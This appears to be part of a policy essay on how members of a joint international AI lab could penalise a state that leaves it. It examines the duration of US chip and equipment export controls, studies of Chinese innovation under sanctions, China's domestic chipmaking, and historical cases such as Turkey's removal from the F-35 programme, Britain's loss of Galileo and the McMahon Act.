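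The threat of retaliation did not stop the United States from issuing the November rule, though Trump's remark about Lutnick suggests the threat may have delayed action against Megaspeed. Among a joint lab's likely members, the Netherlands and South Korea are best placed to bargain as China did.

### Imposing a penalty and keeping it in place

The United States has readily cut off both rivals and allies, at some cost to its own companies, and in one case it acted within a day. Other holder states have been more reluctant. The Dutch and Japanese controls on chipmaking equipment followed American pressure, and Taiwan suspended its restrictions on South Africa within days. No group of governments has yet voted to deny AI chips to a former partner. These cases are therefore good evidence of what the United States would do if it wanted to penalise a leaver, but they provide very little evidence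 of what the other members would do without it.

The restrictions have varied much more in how long they lasted.

| Restriction | Began | Eased | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines for China | 2019 | Still in place | About seven years so far |
| Blackwell chips for China | 2024, when Nvidia launched them | Still in place | About two years so far |
| H200-class chips for China | October 2022 | January 2026 | Three years and three months |
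| H20 chips for China | April 2025 | July 2025 | Three months |
| Subsidiaries of listed companies | September 2025 | November 2025 | Six weeks |
| Foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 12 June 2026 | 1 July 2026, in part | 19 days |
| National chip quotas | Due in May 2025 | Dropped in May 2025 | Never took effect |

The earlier example of a five-year penalty illustrates what this means for deterrence. In it, a state gains 30 by leaving and loses 50 if the penalty lasts all five years, with yearly losses of 2, 6, 10, 14 and 18. The ban on H200-class chips was eased once in three and a quarter years, which would correspond to about a 74% chance of surviving any given year. The largest losses come last, when the penalty has probably ended, so the expected loss is only about 17 (0.74 × 2 + 0.55 × 6 + 0.41 × 10 + 0.30 × 14 + 0.22 × 18). That is less than the 30 it gains, so the state leaves.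 A single case is far too little to establish a rate, and the ban was only partly eased, since China still could not buy Blackwell chips. But the members would have to keep a penalty in place much more reliably than this to deter a state that was tempted to leave.

An automatic penalty would not by itself have prevented any of these reversals. In each case, the restriction was already in force or on its way, and the administration changed its mind because companies pressed it, allies complained, the target retaliated, or the original problem was solved. A government could still lift an automatic penalty by instructing its export agency. The lab would therefore also need to make the penalty hard to relax, for example by requiring the other members to approve every licence for a state that leaves.

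The EUV ban had several advantages that an AI chip ban lacks. An EUV machine is as big as a bus and needs ASML's engineers to install it, so smuggling one is close to impossible. ASML has had plenty of other buyers for these machines and could keep selling older types of machine to China. The ban also needed only one other government to cooperate. AI chips are small, many companies resell or rent them, and Nvidia lobbied hard to keep its Chinese customers.

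This leaves a joint lab with an awkward trade-off between how quickly a penalty hurts and how long it lasts. The cut-off of hosted models hurt fastest, but it lasted less than three weeks. The EUV ban has lasted for years, but a ban of that kind is the slowest to hurt. AI chip restrictions fall somewhere between the two, and American policy has changed most often on chips.

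## Whether being cut off builds up domestic suppliers

A penalty that lasts for years also gives the departing state time to replace what it has lost. Economists have looked for this effect in China, because the United States has restricted sales there several times since 2007 and Chinese records show what companies import, spend on research and patent. Their studies reach different conclusions about the companies that lost access to American goods, but more consistently find that Chinese companies further up the supply chain tended to patent more.

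### When the United States restricted products

In June 2007, BIS began requiring a licence for certain civilian products if the American exporter knew, or should have known, that a Chinese buyer would put them to military use. The draft rule had covered 77 product categories, but BIS dropped 18 after a review. In *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) followed Chinese manufacturers from 2000 to 2013. They compared those that had imported at least one restricted product before 2007 with those that had imported dropped products but no restricted ones. They also controlled for anything that affected a whole county in a given year, such as a local subsidy for patents.

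Relative to the comparison group, the affected companies' imports of restricted products from the United States fell by 89.5%. Their imports of those products from all countries fell by 55.4%, so other foreign suppliers replaced only part of the lost supply. Their sales fell by only 3.4%, while their research spending rose by 49.1% and their patent applications by 41.3%. Patents related to the restricted products rose by 65.1% and other patents by 41.6%, which suggests that many companies redesigned their own products instead of copying the missing part.

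The rise in patents is better established than the rise in research spending. When Liu and colleagues matched each affected company with a very similar one, the rise in patents remained statistically significant but the rise in research spending did not. The number of applications that examiners later approved also rose. Since 2008 Chinese law has ruled out patents on technology already known abroad, so the companies were probably doing more than copying foreign inventions.

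Liu and colleagues compared 1,321 Chinese companies that made restricted products and sold to affected importers with 677 that made dropped products and sold to the other group. The first group's patent applications related to the restricted products rose by 361%, but from a very low level. The increase was 0.07 applications per company per year, which implies a rise from about two to about nine a year for every 100 companies.

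The tax records that show who sold to whom also begin only in 2014, after the period the study covers. Companies that tried to make substitutes and failed might have stopped selling by then, so the sample could over-represent those that succeeded.

### When the United States restricted companies

The Entity List requires a licence for almost anything American that a named company buys. *Technological Decoupling?*, a World Bank study by Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024), matched Chinese companies that the United States put on the list between 2013 and 2019 with unlisted companies that were in the same sectors and had similar patenting records. The companies on the list went on to apply for 9.9% fewer patents, or 14.0% fewer when patents were weighted by how often later ones cited them.

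All of this decline came from companies that had previously worked with American inventors. Patenting by the other companies rose overall, but did not clearly change among those already patenting in a given year.

*Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) estimates from company accounts for 2012 to 2024 that listing also reduced revenue by 58%, employment by 33% and assets by 36%. Solvency did not change significantly, so most of the companies probably shrank without failing. The accounts do not show whether companies moved business to new affiliates to get around the list, so some of the lost revenue may have gone there.

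Albertson and colleagues also cite four recent studies in which listed companies did more research or filed more patents. The World Bank result is therefore in the minority, and the type of control cannot fully explain why it differs from the 2007 study, though it probably explains part of the difference. A company affected by the 2007 rule lost access to some parts but kept most of its customers and could still work with American inventors. A listed company could lose software, services, partners and foreign customers all at once, and then have less money for research.

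The studies also covered different kinds of companies. The 2007 study looked at about 10,000 importers, most of them fairly ordinary manufacturers. The World Bank found 182 companies in its patent data that the United States had listed. Even before they were listed, these companies had on average patented far more than other Chinese companies, so they may have had less room to improve.

The World Bank study's findings on suppliers do match those of the 2007 study. After the listings, Chinese companies patented slightly more if they were in fields whose inventions the listed companies drew on, and less if they were in fields that built on the listed companies' inventions. A cut-off therefore seems to move research towards replacing what is missing, but it also does some harm to the industries that would have used it.

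### From a patent to a usable chip

A patent records a claim to a new idea, and a company can get one without ever making a product. Chip factories care much more about yield, the share of the chips on a wafer that work. A simple formula for it is

Y = e^(−AD)

where A is the area of the chip and D is the average number of serious defects per square centimetre. Suppose a factory has 0.1 defects per square centimetre. About 90% of its phone chips, at one square centimetre each, would work, but only 45% of its AI processors, at eight square centimetres each. If it had twice as many defects, the yield of the phone chips would fall to 82% and that of the AI processors to 20%. Manufacturers can save some faulty chips by switching off the broken parts, so real yields can be higher.

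A country could therefore make good phone chips and still throw away most of its AI processors. In February 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that Huawei had raised the yield of its AI processors from about 20% to nearly 40% in a year, close to the improvement in this example. Patent counts would not show such a gain in yield. Liu and colleagues leave open whether the extra patents in their study led to lasting gains in technology or productivity.

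### Engineers who lose their colleagues

A state that left a joint AI lab would resemble the companies that had American collaborators. Its best engineers would have spent years working with people in other member countries, and leaving would end much of that work even if the members withheld no chips. The World Bank's result suggests that losing these collaborations would by itself hurt the state's research.

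The average fall of about 10% is not crippling, but the average includes companies with no American collaborators, so companies that had them presumably saw a larger fall. Cao and colleagues also find that the listed companies with the strongest patent records lost less, and that companies that had worked with Americans collaborated more with European inventors afterwards. A departing state could also look for new partners, but many of the best would be in countries that had stayed in the lab.

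Former colleagues can also take knowledge with them. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had built a prototype EUV machine. It produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip, which the government was targeting for 2028. Hiring people who had already built such machines probably saved China years of work.

Engineers from an AI lab could train models, write efficient software and perhaps help design a processor, but few would know how to polish an EUV mirror or keep a chip factory clean. Their experience would help a departing state get more out of the chips it had kept, but it would help much less with making new ones unless the lab had also developed its own hardware.

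### What China can make now

China has had more time and money to replace foreign supplies than any departing state would. Its leading AI chip is Huawei's Ascend. Huawei's head, Eric Xu, says Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China (ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*, 2026), although Nvidia cannot sell its best chips there.

Huawei cannot make enough of its Ascend AI chips. It recently raised the price of the Ascend 950DT by 60% and told customers that components were scarce (The Straits Times, *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign*, 2026). In September it brought forward the training version of its next chip by nine months, but admitted that supply could not keep up with demand (Peddie, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, 2026).

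The chips are also more useful for running models than for training them. The Chinese developer DeepSeek plans to run its models on at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in a new data centre in Inner Mongolia. But The Straits Times reports that DeepSeek and other leading Chinese labs still train their models largely on Nvidia chips. Huawei tries to make up for weaker chips by linking more of them, and will soon offer clusters of as many as 100,000. This can work where electricity and chips are plentiful, but Huawei is short of chips.

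High-bandwidth memory may limit production as much as the processors do. American controls have cut Chinese companies off from the latest products of all three leading suppliers. Huawei's Ascend 950 series is its first to use memory it designed itself, but the company has said little about how much of that memory it can make. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in September 2025 that CXMT, the main Chinese memory maker, could produce enough in 2026 for about 250,000 to 300,000 of Huawei's older 910C processors. DeepSeek's order alone would use a large part of a supply that size.

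Chinese companies have made more progress with etching tools. Reuters reported in December 2025 that the toolmaker Naura had put etching machines into use on 14-nanometre production lines and was testing them on one of SMIC's 7-nanometre lines. Naura had also learned to make replacement parts for machines from the American company Lam Research, which could no longer service them.

Lithography is further behind but is advancing faster than some forecasters expected. In July 2026, reports emerged that a state-backed group in Shanghai had begun producing immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which put water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. The machines can print 28-nanometre features in one exposure, and factories can reach about 7 nanometres by exposing the same layer several times, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026). A month earlier,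 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had predicted that China would not make such machines on a commercial scale until the mid-2030s.

That forecast may still be partly right, depending on what counts as commercial scale. The group planned to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027 (James, *China begins mass production of homegrown immersion chipmaking machines in major breakthrough*, 2026). ASML sells more than 100 comparable machines a year. The Chinese machines are also still less advanced than ASML's (Evertiq, *Kina inleder serieproduktion av egen DUV-litografiutrustning*, 2026). The first customers are SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT, and the number of good wafers they get from the machines will matter more than the delivery date.

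EUV remains the largest gap. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) reports that the start-up Langdao Silex presented a 15-watt EUV light source in October 2026 and said that 90% of it was Chinese-made. ASML needed about 250 watts before EUV was practical for factories. A complete machine also needs extremely precise mirrors and a stage that moves the wafer without blurring the image.

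Langdao Silex hopes to sell its light source within three to five years, but experts doubt that China can build a commercially viable EUV machine within a decade (Jo, 2026, *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*). Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University told Jo that state-backed projects are under pressure to show results, and that publicising a prototype can attract money. An announcement is therefore not proof of a working replacement, but the ten-year forecast isn't reliable either, given what happened with DUV.

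Without EUV, Chinese factories make their best chips with repeated DUV exposures, which take longer and create more chances for defects. TSMC began mass-producing 7-nanometre chips in 2018 and 2-nanometre chips in late 2025. China can make 7-nanometre chips in large numbers but not yet the next generation, 5-nanometre chips, so by this measure its factories are at least six years behind.

### Half the machines must be Chinese

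The Chinese government also guarantees domestic toolmakers some customers. Reuters reported in December 2025 that chipmakers must buy at least half the equipment for new production capacity from Chinese suppliers. The rule is unpublished, and officials enforce it when a company applies to build or expand a factory. They relax it for advanced production lines if no good Chinese machine is available.

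This helps toolmakers with a problem that money alone does not solve. Engineers improve a new machine by seeing how it fails in a working factory, but a factory has little reason to risk expensive wafers on an unproven machine. The government gives toolmakers that experience by requiring chipmakers to take the risk, which lowers the chipmakers' yields and slows their production.

FPIF's *The Chip War with China Is Failing*, an opinion article, says that China supplied only 13.6% of its own chipmaking equipment in 2024 and aimed for about 50% by 2025. The share varies widely by type of machine. Analysts told Reuters that China was already about 50% self-sufficient in machines for cleaning wafers and removing photoresist, the light-sensitive coating, which are much easier to make than lithography machines.

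A departing state could copy the rule only if it had toolmakers to protect. In Canada or Australia, which have no broad chip equipment industry, the rule would mostly stop companies from building factories. In Japan it would change little, because Japanese toolmakers already sell to the world's leading factories. It would make the most difference in a country with some promising toolmakers and enough chip factories to give them work.

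### Did the controls create the drive?

Critics of the American controls argue that they gave China both a motive to replace foreign suppliers and a captive market for the replacements. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* argues that the controls are "inadvertently catalyzing" a more urgent and unified push for self-sufficiency. A former Naura employee told Reuters that chipmakers such as SMIC had preferred American machines and hardly gave Chinese ones a chance until the restrictions left them no choice. The ban on Nvidia's best chips likewise removed Huawei's strongest competitor.

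Defenders of the controls reply that China had chosen self-reliance long before. The main state investment fund for chips, the Big Fund, dates from 2014. It spent about $20 billion in its first phase and had another $28 billion for a second, which began in 2019. Made in China 2025, an industrial plan from 2015, set a target for Chinese-made chips to supply 70% of the domestic market within ten years. They argue that China would have tried to replace foreign suppliers anyway, and that the controls slowed it down by denying it EUV machines, parts and expert help.

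China's production figures fit this second account better, at least for ordinary chips. *Throwing sand in the chips* (2026) reports that China's share of world chip production rose by up to 18 percentage points during 2023. Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino think this was probably due to factories built under earlier industrial policies. A chip factory usually takes two years or more to build, so most that opened in 2023 must have been started before the controls of October 2022. But the controls mostly did not restrict older kinds of chips, so this growth is weak evidence about AI chips.

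Foreign equipment also helped China expand. Using monthly trade data from January 2017 to August 2024, Bonnet and colleagues compared exports to China of products under American controls with exports the controls did not affect. They found that equipment exports to China from producers outside the United States rose by 66.2%, or about $11 billion a year. In a stricter version of the test, the rise was about 37%. Exports from the EU more than doubled, while Taiwan's fell.

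Some of these purchases were probably a precaution against further controls, and they gave Chinese chipmakers less reason to wait for domestic machines. If the members of a joint lab withheld equipment together, a departing state would have a stronger reason to develop its own but much less foreign equipment to use in the meantime.

The two accounts are compatible if chip controls and equipment controls have opposite effects. A chip ban increases demand for domestic chips, and an equipment ban limits how many of them domestic factories can make. Huawei's 60% price rise fits this pattern. Demand for its chips exceeds supply, partly because customers cannot buy Nvidia's best chips and partly because Chinese factories cannot buy the best chipmaking machines. A joint lab that withheld chips but kept selling equipment would therefore help the departing state's chipmakers the most.

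Spending more on research also doesn't guarantee faster progress. Suppose a cut-off makes companies spend 49% more on research, as in the 2007 study, but each unit of spending achieves a third less because they have lost foreign tools and colleagues. They then progress about as fast as before (1.49 × 0.67 ≈ 1). If the loss is larger than a third, the cut-off slows them down. Nobody has measured this loss for Chinese chipmakers.

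Researchers could help settle the dispute by studying chip equipment the way Liu and colleagues studied the 2007 rule, comparing machines under American controls with similar machines that anyone could still sell. If Chinese suppliers' market share rose at the same rate in both groups, industrial policy would be the better explanation. If it rose faster for the restricted machines, and only after the restrictions began, the controls probably mattered. The comparison would have to account for how hard each machine is to make, since Chinese companies would probably have started with the easier ones anyway.

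Researchers could learn more from factory purchasing records, which could show whether a chipmaker chose a Chinese machine because a foreign supplier had lost its licence, because officials insisted on it, or because it was good enough and cheaper. They could also compare chips with other industries in Made in China 2025. Chinese companies became world leaders in electric cars without a comparable ban on foreign technology, so the plan could succeed without one in some industries. But chips depend on far more specialised foreign equipment, so this comparison would be suggestive at best.

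China limited H200 imports after the United States allowed them, which suggests that its drive for domestic chips no longer depends on the US export controls, though it doesn't show what started the drive. Similarly, lifting a penalty on a state that had left a joint lab might not undo the penalty's effect. Once that state had built factories and promised them customers, its companies and workers would have a strong interest in keeping foreign chips out.

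### A middle-sized state on its own

Most states that might leave a joint lab have a much smaller domestic market than China, so they would have to spread the very high fixed costs of chipmaking over fewer chips. Suppose an AI chip industry costs $20 billion to set up and its equipment lasts five years. For a country that needs a million chips a year, the setup cost is $4,000 per chip. For a country that needs 50,000 a year, it is $80,000 per chip, which is more than many leading AI chips cost, even before paying for materials or labor.

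The $20 billion figure is also optimistic, because it is roughly the price of one advanced factory equipped with the best foreign machines, and the lab's members would refuse to sell those machines. The departing state would have to develop its own machines too, or use old ones and accept lower yields. It could try to spread the cost by exporting chips, but the members would have closed their markets to them, and elsewhere it would have to compete with Huawei.

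Capital might be a smaller obstacle than it appears. The first two phases of the Big Fund came to about $48 billion, which an economy the size of Canada's could raise over a decade by setting aside around 0.2% of its output each year. But China also spent heavily through local governments, state banks and private companies, and it already had many of the factories, suppliers and engineers that the money went to. A country without them would need years to train people before it could use that much money well.

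Companies with more experience also seem to cope better. In the 2007 study, the increase in patents was larger among companies that had applied for patents before, and the World Bank found that the strongest inventors suffered less from being on the Entity List. States that already held part of the supply chain would probably be best able to replace lost supplies.

South Korea is the clearest example. Samsung makes some of the world's most advanced processors there, both Samsung and SK Hynix make high-bandwidth memory, and several start-ups design AI chips. If South Korea left the lab, it could probably produce a usable AI chip without buying one from abroad, as long as its existing EUV machines kept working. China has spent years trying to reach that position. The United Kingdom has excellent chip designers but no factory that can make advanced processors, so it would have much more to build.

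Even a capable state may take too long to replace its foreign suppliers. Companies in the 2007 study increased their research within two years, but China has been unable to buy ASML's EUV machines since 2019 and has no domestic replacement in use. In the earlier example, where each member doubles its computing power every year and the departing state loses 10% of its chips a year, that state has 9% of a member's computing power after three years. A domestic industry that took ten years to build would be too late to prevent this, though it could give the state more bargaining power later.

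### Buying from China instead

A middle-sized state would probably find it easier to buy chips from China than to make its own. The Straits Times reports that Huawei, which leads a Beijing-backed campaign to sell Chinese AI technology abroad, is looking at markets such as Malaysia and Egypt. A state that had just lost access to American chips would be an obvious customer.

Huawei's shortage would limit how much it could sell, but it might still be able to supply a small buyer. An order for 50,000 chips would be less than a third of the number DeepSeek plans to use in a single data centre. The Chinese government might be willing to make a few domestic customers wait to draw a state away from a US-led lab. It could hardly do the same for Germany or Japan, whose companies would want far more chips.

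The chips would be more useful to a departing state for running models than for training them. Chinese developers already run models on them, so a government that had left the lab over money could probably keep providing AI to its public services. A government that wanted to train a rival to the lab's best model would have more trouble, since even DeepSeek still relies on Nvidia for training. That government's engineers would also have to adapt software written for Nvidia's chips and learn new ways to keep a large cluster running.

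The United States could try to block these sales. In May 2025, BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world could violate American export controls, because Huawei probably developed or made them with American technology. A company that also sold goods in the United States might not take the risk. A government that had already lost American chips and cloud services would have less to fear, although banks could still worry about further sanctions.

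Every state that switched to Huawei would also give it more money and experience, which would weaken the penalty for the next state to leave. If China belonged to the lab, as in Goldstein and Salib's proposal, a departing state could no longer turn to Huawei, and no other outside supplier could replace it soon.

China would have reasons to take advantage of a state that had left the lab. A member that can choose between Nvidia and Huawei can refuse unreasonable terms from either. Once it has left and the other members have cut it off, it can buy only from Huawei, and China could ask for a higher price, political support or access to what the state's engineers learned in the lab. A Chinese offer might therefore be more useful to a government before it leaves than after, because it could use the offer to get better terms from the other members.

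## What happened to states cut out of other shared technologies

A state that left a joint AI lab would lose technologies it had helped to develop, unlike China, which was never a partner in the technologies it lost. A few governments have lost their place in joint projects on fighter aircraft, satellites and nuclear technology. In most cases, their partners forced them out or threatened to.

### Turkey and the F-35

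The F-35 is a stealth fighter that the United States developed with eight partner countries. Turkey joined in 2002 and planned to buy about 100 aircraft. Turkish companies did an estimated 6 to 7% of the programme's industrial work, including making sections of the fuselage, according to Newdick (2026), in *Turkey's F-35 Comeback Bid Still Hinges On Getting Rid Of Russian S-400s*.

In July 2019, Turkey received the first parts of the S-400, a Russian air defence system. American officials feared that its radars would gather data that could help Russia detect the F-35, and five days after the delivery the White House announced that Turkey would be removed from the F-35 programme. Turkey lost its planned fleet, including six aircraft that the manufacturer had already built. Its companies lost contracts worth about $9 billion over the life of the programme, according to Daily Sabah.

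The partners paid much less than Turkey lost. The Pentagon expected to spend $500 million to $600 million on finding new suppliers, according to Defense Daily's *Turkey Officially Removed From F-35 Program*. TurDef's *GAO* later put the cost at $108 million, citing the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. The two figures may not cover the same costs. Even $600 million is a fifteenth of the $9 billion in contracts that Turkish companies lost, although they would have kept only part of that money as profit.

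Replacing the Turkish suppliers took longer than the Pentagon had planned. It began looking for alternatives before Turkey's removal from the F-35 programme, and in May 2019 it asked Congress to let it redirect $206 million to the search, according to Defense Archives' *Five years after their suspension from the F-35 program*. It planned to stop buying Turkish parts by March 2020. By May 2020 it had found new sources for all 1,005 parts, but manufacturers were still making 15 key parts too slowly, as Breaking Defense (2020) reported from a GAO audit. The programme therefore kept accepting Turkish parts until about 2022, according to Daily Sabah's *Turkey's departure from F-35 program could worsen supply chain issues*.

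Turkey was the only source of about 400 F-35 parts, but none was as hard to replace as an EUV machine. If a joint lab penalised a state with suppliers like Turkey's, the other members could probably replace those suppliers within a few years at a bearable cost.

Turkey then looked for other fighters. The United States approved the sale of 40 new F-16s in 2024, but progress has been slow. Turkey also tried to buy up to 40 Eurofighter Typhoons, which four European countries make together. Germany resisted, and Turkey did not sign a deal for 20 until October 2025, six years after losing the F-35. Both are capable aircraft, but neither is stealthy.

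Turkey's longer-term answer to its removal from the F-35 programme is KAAN, a stealth fighter of its own. It began the project in 2010, before the removal, which probably made KAAN more urgent. The aircraft first flew in February 2024, powered by two American F110 engines. In September 2025, Turkey's foreign minister, Hakan Fidan, said that licences for more engines were stuck in the US Congress and that production could not start without them. Turkish engineers are developing a replacement engine, but it will probably not be ready before the 2030s. Newdick still counted engine supply among KAAN's main problems in December 2026. Turkey has replaced much of what it lost, but the United States can still hold up KAAN's production by withholding engines.

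Turkey may yet return to the F-35 programme. On 1 December 2026, President Trump said Turkey had agreed to give up its S-400s (Abdalla 2026, *Trump says Turkey will give up Russian S-400s*). Turkey wants 100 aircraft on the terms of its original deal (The Levant Files 2026, *Turkey Ready to Relinquish S-400 Ownership in Bid to Rejoin F-35 Programme*). It hopes to settle the matter before a new Congress takes over on 3 January (Mandalidis 2026, *F-35 and KAAN*). But nobody has announced where the S-400s would go, and the Greek defence minister says Saudi Arabia has dismissed the idea of taking them. Turkish officials said on 3 December that talks would continue (Hürriyet Daily News, *Defense officials*).

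The main obstacle is a law Congress passed in December 2019, which bars the United States from transferring F-35s to Turkey while Turkey has the S-400 and requires officials to certify to Congress that the systems are gone. The State Department told Newdick's publication that its position had not changed. Trump has been raising Turkey's hopes since at least September 2025, but he cannot lift this ban by himself the way he could lift the ban on H200 chips. A joint lab that wanted a lasting penalty would therefore do better to have it written into statutes than into agency rules.

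Returning to the programme might not restore everything Turkey lost. It could buy the aircraft, but other companies now make the parts that Turkish companies used to make, and they would resist giving the work back. Similarly, a state that rejoined a joint lab might be able to buy chips again but find that its own suppliers had lost their customers.

### Britain and Galileo

Galileo is the European Union's satellite navigation system. Anyone can use its open signal, but its encrypted signal, the Public Regulated Service, is for armed forces, police and other government users. As an EU member, Britain helped pay for the system. British companies built the navigation payloads for most of the satellites and did much of the encryption work.

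Britain lost its role in Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system, by leaving the EU. Under rules the EU had adopted in 2011, while Britain was a member, countries outside the EU could use Galileo's secure signal only by agreement and could not take part in its most sensitive work. The European Commission applied these rules to Britain as it prepared to leave, so no vote to penalise it was needed. The Montreal Protocol would similarly apply its rules for non-members to a state that withdrew.

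The British government argued that this would hurt both sides. It warned that shutting Britain out entirely could delay Galileo by up to three years and cost up to €1 billion, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Brexit Effects Extend to Medium-Earth Orbit*. It also reminded the EU that some of Galileo's sensor stations were in British overseas territories, as LSE's *Britain will be scrambling hard to put Galileo at the centre* (2018) describes, but the EU did not give way.

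Even as a non-member, Britain should have been able to negotiate use of Galileo's secure signal, as the United States was doing, according to The Register's *Galileo, here we go again* (2018). But the British armed forces wanted to know how the signal worked before they trusted it to guide missiles, so the government asked for a role in the design and a seat on the decision-making committees. The EU reserved these for members. A state that left a joint AI lab might likewise turn down hosted models it could not inspect, at least for military use.

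Britain lost access to Galileo's secure signal and any part in developing the system. Talk Satellite's *UK Participating in EU* reports that British companies could still bid for contracts through subsidiaries in the EU, so some could keep the business by moving the work abroad. Britain also lost EGNOS, a European service that corrects satellite signals so that aircraft can land more safely in poor weather. The loss mattered most to small airports without expensive landing equipment on the ground.

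The government first planned a complete navigation system of its own. In August 2018 it committed £92 million to study one, according to The Aerospace Corporation (2019). Building it would have cost an estimated £5 billion, according to SatNews' *UK to Launch £5Billion Galileo Replacement as MoD Identifies EU 'Security Flaw'* (2020). The New World's *Government wasted £64 million on post-Brexit GPS scheme before it was abandoned* reports that the programme ended in September 2020 with outline plans and no satellites, after ministers had spent £64 million.

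The UK government said in *Government to explore new ways of delivering 'sat nav' for the UK* that it would look for newer and cheaper ways to provide satellite navigation. It had already put $500 million into OneWeb, a bankrupt satellite internet company, though a parliamentary committee doubted that OneWeb's satellites would make a good navigation system, according to FLYER's *UK stance on satellite positioning criticised*. Two years later, another committee called the lack of progress unacceptable, Janes reported.

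Britain is now funding backups in case satellite signals fail, whoever owns the satellites, instead of a full satellite system. The UK government's *UK Space Strategy* (2026), as quoted in RNTF's *New UK Space Strategy has lots on Resilient PNT* (2026), commits £248 million to a national centre for accurate time, £71 million to a network of ground-based radio transmitters, £205 million to research on quantum sensors and £59 million to European Space Agency programmes. The total of £583 million is just over a tenth of the estimate for the full satellite system.

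Britain could give up because the American GPS serves the same purpose, and Britain's armed forces already had access to its military signal. About 90% of British users relied on GPS, according to *Prioritizing PNT* (Brammer, 2026). Losing Galileo therefore did little immediate harm, but it left Britain more dependent on the United States.

Britain has not returned to Galileo, although it rejoined Copernicus, the EU's Earth observation programme, in 2024. A Commission official has said the EU is open to negotiating Britain's return to its space programmes, according to RNTF's *Galileo replacement gets green light after UK snubbed EU return*. Vallance (2025) wrote in *Letter from Minister Vallance to Lord Berkeley* that the government had not yet decided how to regain even a service like EGNOS, and it was still assessing the options in the 2026 strategy.

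### Britain and the American bomb

Britain had suffered a much harsher cut-off seventy years earlier. Its wartime atomic programme, Tube Alloys, was at first ahead of the American one. In August 1943 the two countries agreed to pool their work, and British scientists joined the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. In 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to keep cooperating after the war.

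Congress ended wartime nuclear cooperation with Britain by passing the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, usually called the McMahon Act. The act shut out all allies, as *The UK in the Global Space Age* describes. Britain had broken no agreement. Most members of Congress did not know about the wartime promises, which the two countries' leaders had kept secret.

Britain lost access to American designs, production methods and nuclear material, though it kept what its scientists remembered. About two dozen of them had worked at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, and one, William Penney, later led the British weapon programme. But the Americans had kept British scientists away from the plants that made plutonium.

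The British government decided in January 1947 to build an atomic bomb and tested one off the coast of Australia on 3 October 1952. This took five years and nine months, longer than the whole Manhattan Project, even though the British already knew that a bomb would work and roughly how to make one. It took so long mainly because Britain had to build reactors and a chemical plant to produce enough plutonium for a test. By the time of the test, the government had spent about £100 million, most of it without Parliament's knowledge.

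A state that left a joint AI lab might have a similar problem with chips, but in one respect it would be worse off than Britain. Britain needed only a few kilograms of plutonium for its first bomb, and the bomb did not become useless when the Americans built a better one. A state that left the lab would need a steady supply of new chips to keep pace.

Britain could also bargain with its claim, under the wartime arrangements, to half of the uranium ore from the Belgian Congo, then the main source for both countries. In January 1948 it gave up most of its share for the next two years in return for some technical information. It got less information than it had hoped for, but it might have got none without the ore.

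Britain and the United States resumed full cooperation with a defence agreement in July 1958, twelve years after the McMahon Act. The Soviet Union had launched the first satellite the previous October, which made the United States keener to pool scientific work with its allies. Britain had also tested a hydrogen bomb in November 1957, which strengthened its case both politically and legally. Congress amended the act to allow the closest cooperation only with an ally that had made "substantial progress" in developing atomic weapons, and Britain was the only country that qualified.

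Congress had in effect rewarded Britain for building the nuclear weapons the act was meant to keep from it. A joint lab that offered better terms of return to former members with strong programmes of their own would give its members a reason to start such programmes before they left. Letting any former member back on the same terms would avoid this.

Twelve years of exclusion had led Britain to build its own nuclear weapon, but it did not want to pay for complete independence. Once cooperation resumed, it saved money by agreeing in 1962 to buy American Polaris missiles for its submarines, and it still relies on American missiles today.

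### Threats that work before anyone is punished

In the late 1970s Congress passed laws that required the United States to cut off economic and military aid to countries that took certain steps towards nuclear weapons. These sanctions have rarely stopped a programme that was already under way. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), the political scientist Nicholas Miller argues that they have still worked, because the threat of a cut-off deters states from starting a programme.

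A government that depends heavily on the United States and believes the threat of sanctions never starts a programme. The governments that do start one mostly have little to lose, so sanctions seldom change their minds. Because of this selection effect, anyone who judges the policy only by the states that were punished will think it is much weaker than it is.

Suppose 20 states consider building a bomb, and 14 of them depend on the United States. The threat of sanctions deters 12 of the 14. The other two underestimate the threat, start programmes, and stop when the sanctions arrive. The six independent states all start programmes and carry on. An observer sees sanctions succeed against two of eight programmes, or 25%. But the policy has prevented or ended 14 of a possible 20 programmes, or 70%.

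Sanctions appear to succeed even less often than this example suggests. *Stopping the Bomb*, a later book by Nicholas Miller of Brown University, finds that they stopped a nuclear weapons programme already under way in only 3 of 22 cases, as Matthew Fuhrmann notes in a collection of reviews (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019, *H-Diplo/ISSF Roundtable XI-9*). Miller also says that nearly a dozen countries began weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, but only a couple have done so since.

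That decline could have other causes, so Miller looked at which states had stopped starting programmes. If the threat was responsible, states that depended on the United States should have become less likely to seek a bomb once Congress had made the threat credible. He found that they did, using data on countries around the world from 1950 to 2000 and a new list of American sanctions. He measured dependence by economic and security ties to the United States. In his doctoral thesis, Miller (2014) concludes that deterrence accounts for most of the decline.

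The timing is the weakest part of this evidence. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, and the main exporters of nuclear technology began coordinating their controls in the mid-1970s. The pattern remains when Miller accounts for whether each state had joined the treaty. But Fuhrmann points out that the treaty may also have changed how states outside it behaved, and that it is hard to tell from the data whether a change came in 1970 or 1976. Julia Macdonald raises the same problem with the export controls. Jayita Sarkar objects that the United States struggled to control the nuclear trade in these years, so its policy as a whole looks less effective once suppliers are included.

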